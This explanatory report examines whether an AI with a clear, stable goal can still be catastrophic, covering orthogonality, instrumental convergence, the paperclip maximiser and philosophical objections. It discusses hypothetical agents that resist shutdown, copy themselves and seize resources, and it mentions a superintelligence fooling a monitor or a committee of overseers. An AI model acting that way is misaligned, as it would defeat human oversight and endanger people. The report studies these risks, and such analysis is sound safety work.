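# Whether a Clearly Specified Goal Can Be Catastrophic Even When Stable

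## What does it mean for a clear and stable goal to be catastrophic?

One of the oldest arguments in AI safety concerns an AI system that works exactly as its makers built it. The system has a precise goal that never changes, and it is good at achieving that goal. Disaster follows because the goal leaves out something people care about and the system is powerful enough for the omission to matter. The argument usually joins two claims that the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with a wide range of final goals are likely to pursue some of the same means, such as resources and continued existence.

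In this debate, "catastrophe" means human extinction or an irreversible loss of comparable size, so a factory fire or a market crash does not qualify. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, described a loss without extinction called a "false utopia", which people today might judge desirable but in which things essential to human flourishing have been permanently lost. Mathematical treatments make the idea exact by comparing the outcome with a world in which no agent acted.

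### Goals, utility and choice

An agent, in the technical sense, is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell applies the word to people, robots, corporations and even thermostats in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with a final one. Money is an instrumental goal for most people and a final goal for a miser. When circumstances change, an agent drops an instrumental goal that is no longer useful, but it has no such reason to drop a final goal.

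To compare options, an agent needs some way of ranking outcomes. A utility function does this by giving each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. When the agent is unsure what an action will lead to, it can weight each outcome's utility by its probability and add up the results:

expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome, given the action × utility of the outcome)

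Suppose an agent runs a paperclip factory, and its utility is the number of paperclips made by the end of the week. It can keep the present machine running, which will certainly yield 100 paperclips, or rebuild the machine, with a 60 per cent chance of 300 and a 40 per cent chance of none.

- Keep the machine: 1 × 100 = 100
- Rebuild it: 0.6 × 300 + 0.4 × 0 = 180

An expected-utility maximiser, meaning an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility, rebuilds. Suppose rebuilding will also poison the stream that supplies the next village, whether or not the new machine works. The agent still rebuilds, even if it can predict the poisoning better than any engineer could, because its utility function does not include the stream. If the designer had deducted 150 for a poisoned stream, rebuilding would score 180 − 150 = 30, and the agent would leave the machine alone.

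Russell traces this way of thinking about choice from Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and not about ends, to Antoine Arnauld, who proposed in 1662 that people should maximise the expected value of the outcome. Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility in 1738, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its axioms in 1944. The founders of AI adopted this idea and measured a machine's intelligence by how well its choices could be expected to serve its objectives, whatever they were. The factory agent did well by that standard, which doesn't measure whether its objective was a good one.

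### Clear, stable, coherent, and still wrong

A goal is clear if it is precise enough to determine how well any outcome meets it. "Make people happy" is not that precise. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagined a programmer trying to write happiness into a machine as a utility function. No programming language has a built-in term for happiness, or for the other high-level human concepts that might define it, so the programmer would eventually have to define happiness using mathematical operators and the contents of memory registers.

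The obvious solution is to replace happiness with something easier to define, such as smiles. In an interview for Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014), Bostrom described how this might lead an AI to fix human facial muscles in the shape of a smile. Counting smiles is a clearer goal than promoting happiness, but the change that makes it clearer also makes it worse.

A goal is stable if it does not change as the agent learns, reasons or gains ability, even if the agent's beliefs and plans do. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) wrote on a mailing list that for a mind bent on making paperclips, "the target is constant, only the aim gets updated". Keith Henson replied that such a mind might start thinking about what paperclips are for and move on to better ways of holding papers together. Henson's suggestion makes sense if paperclips are an instrumental goal. If they are the final goal, the agent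 has no further purpose to rediscover, and so no reason to switch to a better fastener.

Coherence is a property of the agent, not the goal. An agent is coherent if its choices fit together as the pursuit of one consistent set of preferences. It can be coherent without having a stable goal, if it pursues one goal consistently on Monday and a different one just as consistently on Tuesday. A goal can also be stable without being clear, as with the vague, lifelong wish to live well that many people have.

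The factory agent has all three properties. Its goal assigns every outcome a score, the goal never changes, and the agent's choices are consistent with it, yet the village still loses its water. The goal is not correct, because it doesn't capture everything people value and give each thing its proper weight. An agent with a correct goal could still go wrong through ignorance or bad luck, but it could not cause a catastrophe by pursuing its goal well, because a catastrophe would score terribly. This is true by definition, so it offers little reassurance. Russell treats a complete and correct objective as an unlikely special case. Specifying one also requires first deciding whose values count, and Bostrom left open in 2003 how a friendly superintelligence should divide its concern between different people and nonhuman creatures.

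### Inconsistency, drift and omission

Agents go wrong for different reasons, which need different remedies. Some agents are inconsistent. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk given in March 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009) described a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. The traveller burns fuel driving in circles and ends up no better off by their own standards. Other agents can exploit this pattern, which Omohundro thought would push any self-improving system to become coherent. Bostrom was more cautious, arguing that an agent that never meets a clever bookmaker may lose little by leaving some of its beliefs inconsistent. Either way, much of the harm from inconsistency falls on the agent itself, because it is worse at achieving its goals.

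Drift is a different problem, in which an agent acts sensibly at each moment but its goal changes over time. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. People drift too, sometimes knowingly, and Bostrom mentions those who decide to have a child while expecting to value the child later in a way they do not yet. An AI system that began with a good goal could lose it through drift.

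A goal can be clear and stable and still leave out something important. The mathematician Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) describes a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It piles up unsaleable bottles and may bankrupt its owner before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener's more serious example is a machine trained on war games to direct a real war. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing the country's survival.

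*Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) explains why a machine may damage what its goal leaves out rather than merely neglect it. Suppose a system optimises a function of *n* variables, but the objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*. The system will often set the remaining variables to extreme values, because any change in them that helps the objective even slightly is worth making. In the factory example, the purity of the stream is one of the remaining variables, so the agent would add more poison if that meant one more paperclip. Russell's qualifier "often" is needed because some of the things a goal leaves out will have no connection with anything the agent does.

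Better reasoning would help the traveller, and guarding the goal against tampering would save the books, but neither would help the village. The catastrophic case that concerns philosophers here is omission on a very large scale, by an agent that reasons well and has a stable goal.

### The paperclip maximiser

The standard example of such an agent is the paperclip maximiser. It first appears in Bostrom's 2003 paper in a list of ways a superintelligence (an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field) would differ from earlier technologies. Bostrom uses it there only to show that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. One might wish only to serve humanity, with no urge to rebel, while another might have a completely arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist any attempt to alter it. Later in the paper, Bostrom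 describes a well-meaning team of programmers who make a big mistake in designing a machine's goal system, and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

Bostrom explained the steps to Salon eleven years later. People might switch the machine off, which would mean fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to get rid of them. It can also use as many resources as it can find, including the atoms in human bodies. None of these steps requires malice or a misunderstanding of the goal.

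Paperclips are a useful example because they are dull. According to the Alignment Forum's reference entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, they were chosen because they have little apparent danger or emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. The example also isolates the question. It assumes a precise count, a goal that stays fixed, and a highly competent machine. (A real specification would have to define a paperclip, which is harder than it sounds.) *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's later book, similarly notes that what Bostrom calls malignant failures, those that involve human extinction, presuppose enough success to build an agent of unprecedented competence.

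The story has limited value as evidence. It describes a possible agent and what that agent would have reason to do, but it does not show that anyone is likely to build one. A commenter on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate takes place, called it a good story for newcomers and added that nobody believes events will go exactly that way. Andrew Leonard, who interviewed Bostrom for Salon, objected more fundamentally that a machine that clever ought to understand what its makers meant. His objection challenges the orthogonality thesis, and the story alone cannot rebut it because it assumes a machine that understands people and remains indifferent to them.

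People also disagree about what the paperclip example was meant to show. Many readers take it as a warning about bad instructions, in which an AI makes paperclips because somebody asked it to. Yudkowsky, who was probably the first to mention paperclips, on the Extropians mailing list, has since given another account, which the Alignment Forum records. In that account, the designers tried to give the AI some other goal, but its internal processes settled on one that looks arbitrary to humans. The newer name "squiggle maximiser" reflects this account and refers to tiny molecular shapes that nobody requested. Bostrom's 2003 wording, in which programmers make a mistake in designing the goal system, fits the first reading better. The finished agent has a clear and stable goal in both versions, but they differ on where the goal came from, and therefore on whether more careful instructions would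 have helped.

### From chess robots to superintelligence

In a 2008 talk, Omohundro extended the worry from strange goals to ordinary ones, arguing that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and try to take resources unless its makers designed it very carefully. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and expected them in almost every sufficiently powerful system. Bostrom kept the underlying idea in 2012 but disliked the word because it suggests a psychological urge. For example, people with all sorts of aims have good reason to fill out a tax return, though nobody has a drive to do it.

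Bostrom's 2012 paper also gave the argument the two-part form it still has. Its sample goals include counting the grains of sand on Boracay and calculating the decimals of pi. An agent with the pi goal might cooperate with people as long as that produced more decimals. If it came to expect more decimals from destroying humanity, it would change its behavior at once, even though its goal had stayed the same. The 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wide audience and added the term "perverse instantiation", which *Superintelligence 12* explains as an AI doing what people ask in an unforeseen and destructive way.

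In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), adapted from the book *Human Compatible*, Russell described a "standard model" of AI in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. Russell blames this model itself rather than particular goals, because people cannot specify their objectives completely and correctly. Russell's everyday example is the social-media algorithm that maximises clicks and learns to make its users more predictable. In the 2019 article, Russell wrote of "disastrous consequences for democratic systems", but in a later paper claimed only that the effect may be contributing to polarisation and extremism.

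Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the case most forcefully in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. According to Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education site at the University of Texas, its thesis concerns artificial superintelligence built by any group using "anything remotely like current techniques". Kris Yotam's wiki summary of the book begins from the premise that developers "grow" modern AI systems. That premise fits Yudkowsky's reading of the paperclip story better than the popular one, because people who grow a system may never get to write down its goal. It also makes the argument depend more on facts about training. In the review *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier found the book more accessible but less coherent than Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier writing, with premises that they do not fully explain.

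## Can any level of intelligence go with any goal?

The paperclip story depends on an agent that understands the world extremely well and still wants only paperclips. If great intelligence always led to better goals, no such agent could exist and the rest of the argument would fail. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that intelligence does not guarantee better goals.

### Bostrom's thesis

"Orthogonal" means at right angles. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where more or less every point represents an agent that could exist in principle.

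The thesis uses "intelligence" narrowly to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which doesn't include wisdom or decency. Bostrom illustrates this with an imaginary person, taken from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. This person would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the person could still be a flawless planner, and planning skill is what matters for predicting what a powerful system will do.

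The thesis draws support from David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact, including facts about right and wrong, without being moved to act on any of them. Hume's view is disputed, so Bostrom describes three ways the thesis could hold without it. Any one of them would be enough, because the thesis is only about what is possible. An agent might have desires strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produce. It might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the kind of belief that motivates by itself. Or its design might be so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire.

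The words "more or less" in Bostrom's definition allow for some exceptions. A very simple mind may not have the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an agent with an urgent desire to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong (2013) went further and called the thesis false if taken literally. He excluded goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too unwieldy to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down. He did not exclude impossible goals, since a machine could spend its time trying to disprove a basic law of logic. His restricted thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal outside the two excluded groups.

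### Swapping the objective

The most direct argument for the thesis is a recipe. Take a planner that finds actions scoring high on some function, and replace the function. Suppose a route planner knows three ways to reach the next city:

| Route | Minutes | Bakeries passed |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 30 | 0 |
| Through town | 45 | 6 |
| Coast road | 70 | 2 |

The planner lists the routes, predicts what each involves, scores the predictions and picks the route with the highest score. If the score is minus the number of minutes, it picks the motorway, which scores −30. If the score is the number of minutes, it picks the coast road, which scores 70. If the score is the number of bakeries, it picks the route through town. The parts that list routes and predict journeys are the same in all three cases and work equally well.

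In *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, AI researcher Richard Ngo discusses the same trick with Monte Carlo tree search, a method game engines use to explore possible continuations of a game and score how they end. If a programmer flips the sign of every score, the search becomes very good at finding ways to lose.

AIXI is an idealised agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives at least as well as any other agent, up to a constant. No computer could run it, so Armstrong imagines a super-agent like AIXI, with some arbitrary goal, designing a smaller AI to pursue that goal in the real world. If the super-agent would succeed, then the smaller AI is possible, even though the super-agent is not. This will not persuade anyone who doubts that an efficient paperclip maximiser can exist, because they would expect the super-agent to fail.

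The recipe assumes that the part that plans is cleanly separated from the part that scores, but practical programs often give up some of that separation for speed. A real route planner cannot list every route across a country. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard fast method, relies on the fact that driving further never makes a journey shorter. That shortcut doesn't help find the longest route, which is also a harder problem in itself. Computer scientists class finding the longest route that never visits the same place twice as NP-hard, meaning roughly that they expect no method to stay fast on every large map.

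Ngo makes a similar point about Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its designers built in many rules of thumb specific to winning at chess, and they would have had to change these before it could pursue another objective intelligently. They could have made a Deep Blue that plays to lose, but they would have had to redo much of the work that made the original good.

### Minds that learn goals and skills together

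Most modern AI systems acquire their abilities through training, and nobody writes their goals on a separate line of code. Beren Millidge's *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes orthogonality in design, where engineers could build an agent for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, where a finished agent could switch between goals. The route planner has both kinds. A system that learns from reward which actions to take, without planning, usually can't switch goals. Engineers accept this because full planning at every step takes enormous computing power. Such a system may also fail to learn anything irrelevant to its reward, so one trained only to save minutes might know nothing about bakeries. But Bostrom's thesis is about design, and engineers could satisfy it by training a new system for bakeries.

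Training a new system to combine any level of intelligence with any goal does not always work either. Ngo borrows the researcher Ben Garfinkel's idea of "process orthogonality", in which one part of the building process supplies intelligence and another supplies goals, with little effect on each other. Ngo finds this implausible for a typical training process, because a system that trains only on a very simple task will never acquire complex skills. It is more plausible when a system first learns from a huge body of text and a second stage of training then shapes its goals. Ngo leaves open, as an empirical question, how neatly the two stages separate intelligence from goals.

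Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that intelligence and values can't be separated in large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, because these models learn human knowledge and human values from the same documents. Heylighen says such a model would never suggest human flesh as a raw material if asked to design a paperclip factory. In Heylighen's view, removing the model's values would also damage its intelligence, because the values help it pick out what is relevant. An agent with a single fixed utility function would run into the frame problem, which is that any plan has far too many possible consequences to check. A list of obstacles to making paperclips would have to include rust, termites, sunspots and burrowing rodents, and replacing wood with metal to stop the termites would bring more rust.

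If this argument is right, a paperclip maximiser may be impossible, not just impractical. But the frame problem defeats agents that try to check whether every fact is relevant, and an agent with one goal need not do that. A person obsessed with money, for example, also ignores sunspots. Heylighen could answer that this person still relies on evolved fears and tastes. The question is then whether an agent could learn the same shortcuts purely as means to its goal. Heylighen does not prove that it could not, and evidence from how language models learn from human text cannot settle the question for minds built differently.

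In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor doubts that beliefs and goals separate cleanly, even in theory. Suppose a shopkeeper thinks rain and sun are equally likely. Stocking umbrellas is worth 4 if it rains, stocking sunglasses is worth 3 if it is sunny, and unsold stock is worth nothing. A second shopkeeper thinks rain is twice as likely as sun, but cares half as much about anything that happens on a rainy day.

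- First shopkeeper: umbrellas 1/2 × 4 = 2, sunglasses 1/2 × 3 = 1.5
- Second shopkeeper: umbrellas 2/3 × 2 ≈ 1.33, sunglasses 1/3 × 3 = 1

Both stock umbrellas and would agree on every other item too, so nobody could tell from their choices which beliefs and values each one has. Taylor considers this one of the weaker arguments against orthogonality. It is a problem for anyone trying to infer an agent's goal from its behavior, but it matters less for the recipe, since an engineer who writes the two parts separately knows which is which.

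### What someone who denies the thesis must accept

Armstrong recognised that neural networks and people have no separate utility function to replace, and offered arguments that do not need one. If the thesis is false, there must be some goal, call it G, for which all of the following are true:

- No efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world.
- A being with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to design one.
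- A highly motivated human society would also fail, even with a million years and vast knowledge of AI.
- A rich human society that badly wanted to achieve G could not do it.
- Neither could any society of aliens.
- No pattern of rewards could train an efficient agent to pursue G.
- No evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce such an agent.

Armstrong calls these extraordinarily strong claims, and thinks the one about a rich human society contradicts everything known about human nature. But the list is less persuasive than it looks. Armstrong says the later claims follow from the first and only illustrate how strong it is, so anyone with a good reason to accept the first has a reason to accept the rest. And a society that makes paperclips for a reward pursues them only as an instrumental goal. It counts as an example because Armstrong defines goals loosely, so that an agent has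 a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points.

Armstrong also suggests a way to turn a bribe or a threat into something closer to a final goal. A person held at gunpoint may do whatever the gunman demands without becoming any less intelligent. Armstrong's design combines both roles in one program. An intelligent part has survival as its overriding goal, and a simple monitor erases that part if it stops making progress towards G. The program as a whole pursues G, provided that the monitor can measure that progress. This is fairly convincing for an AI of human ability, but a much more intelligent one might fool the monitor. Armstrong admits that a similar design, in which a committee of human-level AIs checks a superintelligence, fails if the superintelligence can trick any committee.

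The better argument that a superintelligence could have any goal uses an oracle, an AI that accurately answers questions about the world. Engineers could connect the oracle to a human-level AI with goal G. That AI would ask the oracle what each possible action would lead to, then choose the best one for G. Anyone who thinks a superintelligence could not have goal G must therefore hold either that nobody could build an oracle or that nobody could use one this way. Like the route planner, this system needs predicting to be separate from scoring, and here the oracle makes the predictions.

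Armstrong distinguishes two ways the thesis could fail for the superintelligences people might build. Under "convergence", they would all end up with one of a small set of goals. That would require builders to fail at giving a machine their chosen goal even when they saw the problem coming and tried to prevent it. Under "incompleteness", large categories of goals would be out of reach. Armstrong concedes that his argument against incompleteness is weaker, although incompleteness alone would contradict the thesis. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Armstrong argues mostly against an extreme form of convergence, and that superintelligent goals could still tend to resemble one another, as human goals do, without any law that forces them to.

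### Is an odd goal a handicap?

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work that Yudkowsky and others edited, separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one, because an agent could exist and still be too clumsy to matter. In the weak form, some possible agent makes paperclips for their own sake, since making paperclips is a solvable problem. In the strong form, that agent need not be twisted, inefficient or have blind spots, and it faces no difficulty beyond that of making paperclips.

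In the supporting argument, aliens offer to pay people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip they make. People would have no special trouble estimating how many paperclips a plan would yield, or searching for a better plan. They would still eat and do research, since both help production. An agent that wanted paperclips without being paid could ask the same questions and get the same answers. Some goals can't be achieved however much is offered, such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even, so Arbital says that agents are "as tractable as their goals".

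The step from the paid agent to the unpaid one is the weak point. People working for pay need no mental defect to pursue a pointless goal, so the strong form would be false if an unpaid paperclip maximiser needed one to avoid noticing that paperclips are pointless. The strong form would also be in doubt if the agent had special difficulty ensuring that it kept wanting paperclips. Arbital accepts both as ways the strong form could turn out to be wrong.

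Another argument on the page relies on the number of possible minds. If a mind takes a million bits to describe, there are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible minds, so the claim that none of them has a given property has that many chances to be false. Arbital notes that a sceptic could use the same reasoning to argue for brilliant minds that think 2 + 2 = 5. A commenter pointed out that there are infinitely many whole numbers, yet none has two different prime factorisations. The number of possible minds is a good reason not to assume that an AI will resemble a person, but it can't show that a particular combination of goal and ability is possible.

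Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, challenged the strong form in the comments. Yudkowsky proposed counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95 per cent as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano wanted the standard to require that the gap shrink towards zero as agents become more sophisticated, and he thought 99 per cent confidence in the thesis was far too high even if the standard were 50 per cent efficiency. An agent might, for instance, have to work constantly to suppress internal processes that promote their own spread instead of its goal. Christiano thought human values were more likely than paperclips to reduce efficiency in this way, so a failure of the thesis could be bad news. However, a small handicap need not be decisive. In Christiano's rough model of a race between two projects, where luck typically changes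 productivity by a factor of two, a 5 per cent disadvantage lowers the weaker project's chance of winning from 50 to about 48 per cent.

Taylor objects to the strong form on different grounds. Taylor takes it to imply that the code for an agent is about as long as the code for its intelligence plus the code for its goal, plus a constant. But goals are defined using concepts, which change as an agent learns. "Paperclip" is a natural category for a mind of roughly human ability but an awkward one for a mind that thinks in terms of fundamental physics. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) argues that agents who have to translate such a goal into each new theory may lose to rivals who value intelligence and power for their own sake. This disadvantage is plausible, but neither essay measures it. Taylor guesses that the angle between intelligence and values is three degrees,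 where zero would mean they move together completely, but admits that it is unclear what question this answers. A commenter preferred 60 degrees. Even a large disadvantage would not refute the weak form, and the 2026 essay grants that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible.

### Possible, likely and unrelated

People often take the thesis to claim much more than this. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that readers wrongly move from "a superintelligence could have almost any goal" to "a superintelligence may well have a harmful goal", and then to "intelligence tells you nothing about goals". In its author's informal poll, 14 of 16 people said the thesis implies little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a differently worded version, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that the name causes confusion, since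 statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean uncorrelated.

Bostrom claimed only that more or less any combination of intelligence and goal is logically possible, and added in a footnote that giving a superintelligent agent a particular goal might be hard in practice. He wrote in the same paper that an AI with a simple goal would be easier to create than one with humanlike values, but this is a claim about engineering that orthogonality does not support. Ngo borrows an analogy from Garfinkel: almost all possible ways of putting together a car leave out the steering wheel, but we can infer very little from this about the cars people build.

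Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, draws the modest conclusion that an AI system's skill at means-end reasoning does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare or be averse to power. If most possible goals give an agent reason to seek power, developers should not be extremely confident before deployment that their system is an exception.

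## Would a sufficiently intelligent agent reject a harmful goal?

A highly intelligent agent built with a harmful goal might not keep it. People sometimes abandon an aim after deciding that it was never worth having, and an agent that reasons better than any person might do so sooner. Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) argues against relying on this possibility. In a short summary of the paper, Dung explains the idea's appeal by citing the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. This is weak evidence about machines, because the scientists had human sympathies before they studied science, and many of them had to flee the regime.

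### Moral facts that move whoever learns them

The most ambitious objection to the orthogonality thesis comes from moral philosophy. It has three premises:

- **Realism:** some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them.
- **Knowledge:** a sufficiently intelligent agent would find out which things these are.
- **Motivation:** an agent that knows what is right is moved to do it, strongly enough to override its other goals.

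A superintelligence would drop any goal it found to be wrong if moral facts exist, it can learn them, and knowing them would motivate it to act on them. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". The objection fails if any of the three premises is false. If there are no moral facts, a more intelligent agent has none to discover. If the facts exist but no agent can learn them, they can't guide anyone. And if an agent can know them without caring, it could understand ethics better than anyone and still pursue a goal such as making paperclips. Häggström imagines a superintelligence that wants only to win games of Go and correctly works out that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments. It would probably react with "so what", since the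 commandments have no bearing on Go.

Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers, in which about 65 per cent of metaethicists (specialists in the nature of morality) accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41 per cent favoured internalism, the view that moral judgements motivate by their very nature, and 45 per cent favoured the opposite view. If the two opinions were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). The true share is probably lower, because Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. Many internalists hold a weaker view, on which moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or on which other desires can defeat the motivation. On either version, moral judgements would not restrain a strange mind with one overwhelming desire.

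Dung grants strong internalism for the sake of argument and finds that it still doesn't show that a superintelligence would reject a harmful goal. Philosophers test internalism against the amoralist, a person who can write excellent ethics papers and give good moral advice but feels no pull to act on any of it. Strong internalists usually accept that such people could exist but deny that they make real moral judgements, because someone who says "I ought to" without any motivation isn't using the words in the normal sense. A superintelligence might likewise explain why killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips, even if, as strong internalists would say, it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

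The realist's argument assumes that a superintelligent agent would have moral knowledge and that this knowledge would motivate it. The second premise is false if an agent can have moral knowledge without being motivated by it. If motivation is instead part of moral knowledge, the first premise is in doubt, because skill at prediction and planning no longer guarantees that an agent has such knowledge. A realist could insist that an agent without real moral knowledge isn't superintelligent, but the agent could still outplan people whatever they called it.

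*Against Coercion* (2026) claims that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to. But the paper also says that people can break moral laws, unlike physical ones, and that this is why we praise and blame them. People often break rules they know perfectly well. If a genuine moral agent can do the same, the claim that the AI will adopt the objective values is too strong.

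Someone can believe in moral facts and still accept the orthogonality thesis. In the LessWrong discussion *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, one commenter who is "very much a moral realist" accepts the thesis because it concerns an agent's goals, not its beliefs about ethics. The commenter grants that a paperclip maximiser could discover that making paperclips is wrong, but asks how the discovery would change its behavior.

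Even if all three premises are true, humans might not be safe. Häggström cites a passage in *Superintelligence* where Bostrom considers whether the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A moral superintelligence would then have reason to turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", the arrangement that produces the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so people would die. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which almost the whole accessible universe becomes hedonium and people keep the Milky Way. Dung accepts that a moral superintelligence might cause human extinction if extinction were morally good, and thinks people probably ought not to resist in that case. Many people would disagree, but either way a morally perfect agent could still be catastrophic for humans.

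### A goal that the agent has to work out

*Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) starts from the complexity of goals rather than from moral facts. Most goals are too complicated to write down in advance. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody could use because all the paper and people have been turned into clips. An agent would therefore have to learn the details of its goal, which raises what Petersen calls "Hume's dilemma". If the agent corrects its goal by some deeper standard, that standard was its real final goal all along. If it has no deeper standard, the change is arbitrary and the agent hasn't learned anything.

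Petersen's answer is coherence. The agent adjusts its possible goals, plans and beliefs until they support one another, without treating any of them as untouchable. Petersen then argues in four steps that this would make the agent ethical:

1. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its own future selves. Parfit's imaginary person who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays fails this test. As the philosopher Sharon Street points out, someone like that would book a painful operation for a Tuesday, knowing that they would want to cancel when the day came, and might have to hire thugs to drag themselves there.
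2. Software can copy itself and swap memories, so no sharp line separates an agent's future selves from other agents that carry on its goals.
3. The same connection runs backwards to the people who designed the agent. To work out what its goal is, it should consider what they wanted, which was presumably paperclips that people could use.
4. No sharp line separates the designers' goals from everyone else's, so the agent has to make all of these goals fit together, and Petersen thinks that doing this plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

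The weakest part of the argument is the move from understanding the designers to sharing their aims. A daughter may know exactly why her parents wanted her to be a dentist and still become a drummer without being incoherent. Blurring the line between self and others does not produce kindness either. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants to maximise suffering. This Caligula could accept that his victims differ from him only by degree and still try to make them suffer. *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) still treats the puzzle about the deeper standard as one of the unsolved problems of teaching values to a machine.

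Petersen gives only about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. His argument also makes an exception for simple goals that an agent doesn't have to learn. Engineers might specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and range of sizes, and leave the agent to find out how to make one. If such a goal were enough to get a superintelligence going, Petersen writes, "we would still be in serious trouble". The clear, stable goals discussed in this report fall under that exception.

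### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to the logic of the standard argument, which they reconstruct roughly as follows:

- **Premise 1:** Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
- **Premise 2:** Any level of intelligence can accompany any goal.
- **Conclusion:** Superintelligent AI poses a risk of human extinction.

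They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the premise about control, it means general intelligence, the kind people have, but much more of it. In the premise about goals, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. An argument that switches meanings like this is invalid, however plausible its premises are.

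Müller and Cannon argue that using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout doesn't solve the problem. If it means general intelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds ours should be able to reflect on its goals and revise them, as people can, so it's no longer obvious that such a mind could keep just any goal. If it means instrumental intelligence, a chess program is already superhuman and threatens nobody, because it knows nothing about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to look outside the game and notice that it needs electricity, or that its opponent can be bribed. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can widen its view that far wouldn't also consider whether winning matters.

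They illustrate this with an imaginary Go program called AlphaGo+++. In the usual story, the program can think that robbing a bank would let it bribe its opponent, or that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning. They find it arbitrary that the same program apparently can't think that being stabbed would hurt its opponent, or that some things matter more than Go.

Häggström answers that the program can think all of these things, but that considering a claim is different from being able to conclude that it is true. A more intelligent agent may be less able to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because intelligence includes the ability to avoid false beliefs. If "killing all humans has negative utility" means that killing them leads to fewer wins at Go, the claim is false when the number of wins stays the same, and the program is right to reject it. If the claim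 means that killing causes suffering, the program can accept it and still not care. Häggström therefore sees no need for two kinds of intelligence. All the reasoning in the paperclip story, including any reasoning about ethics, serves the goal of making paperclips.

Müller and Cannon list four ways in which an agent might fail to change its goal through reflection, and Häggström considers each of them:

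| What the agent does | Häggström's verdict |
|---|---|
| It can't reflect on its goal | Impossible, because a superintelligence can do whatever people can |
| It can reflect but doesn't | Possible, and may depend on its design |
| It reflects but keeps its goal | What usually happens, apart from unusual cases such as threats |
| It revises its goal but doesn't act on the new one | Impossible, because a goal is what the agent acts towards |

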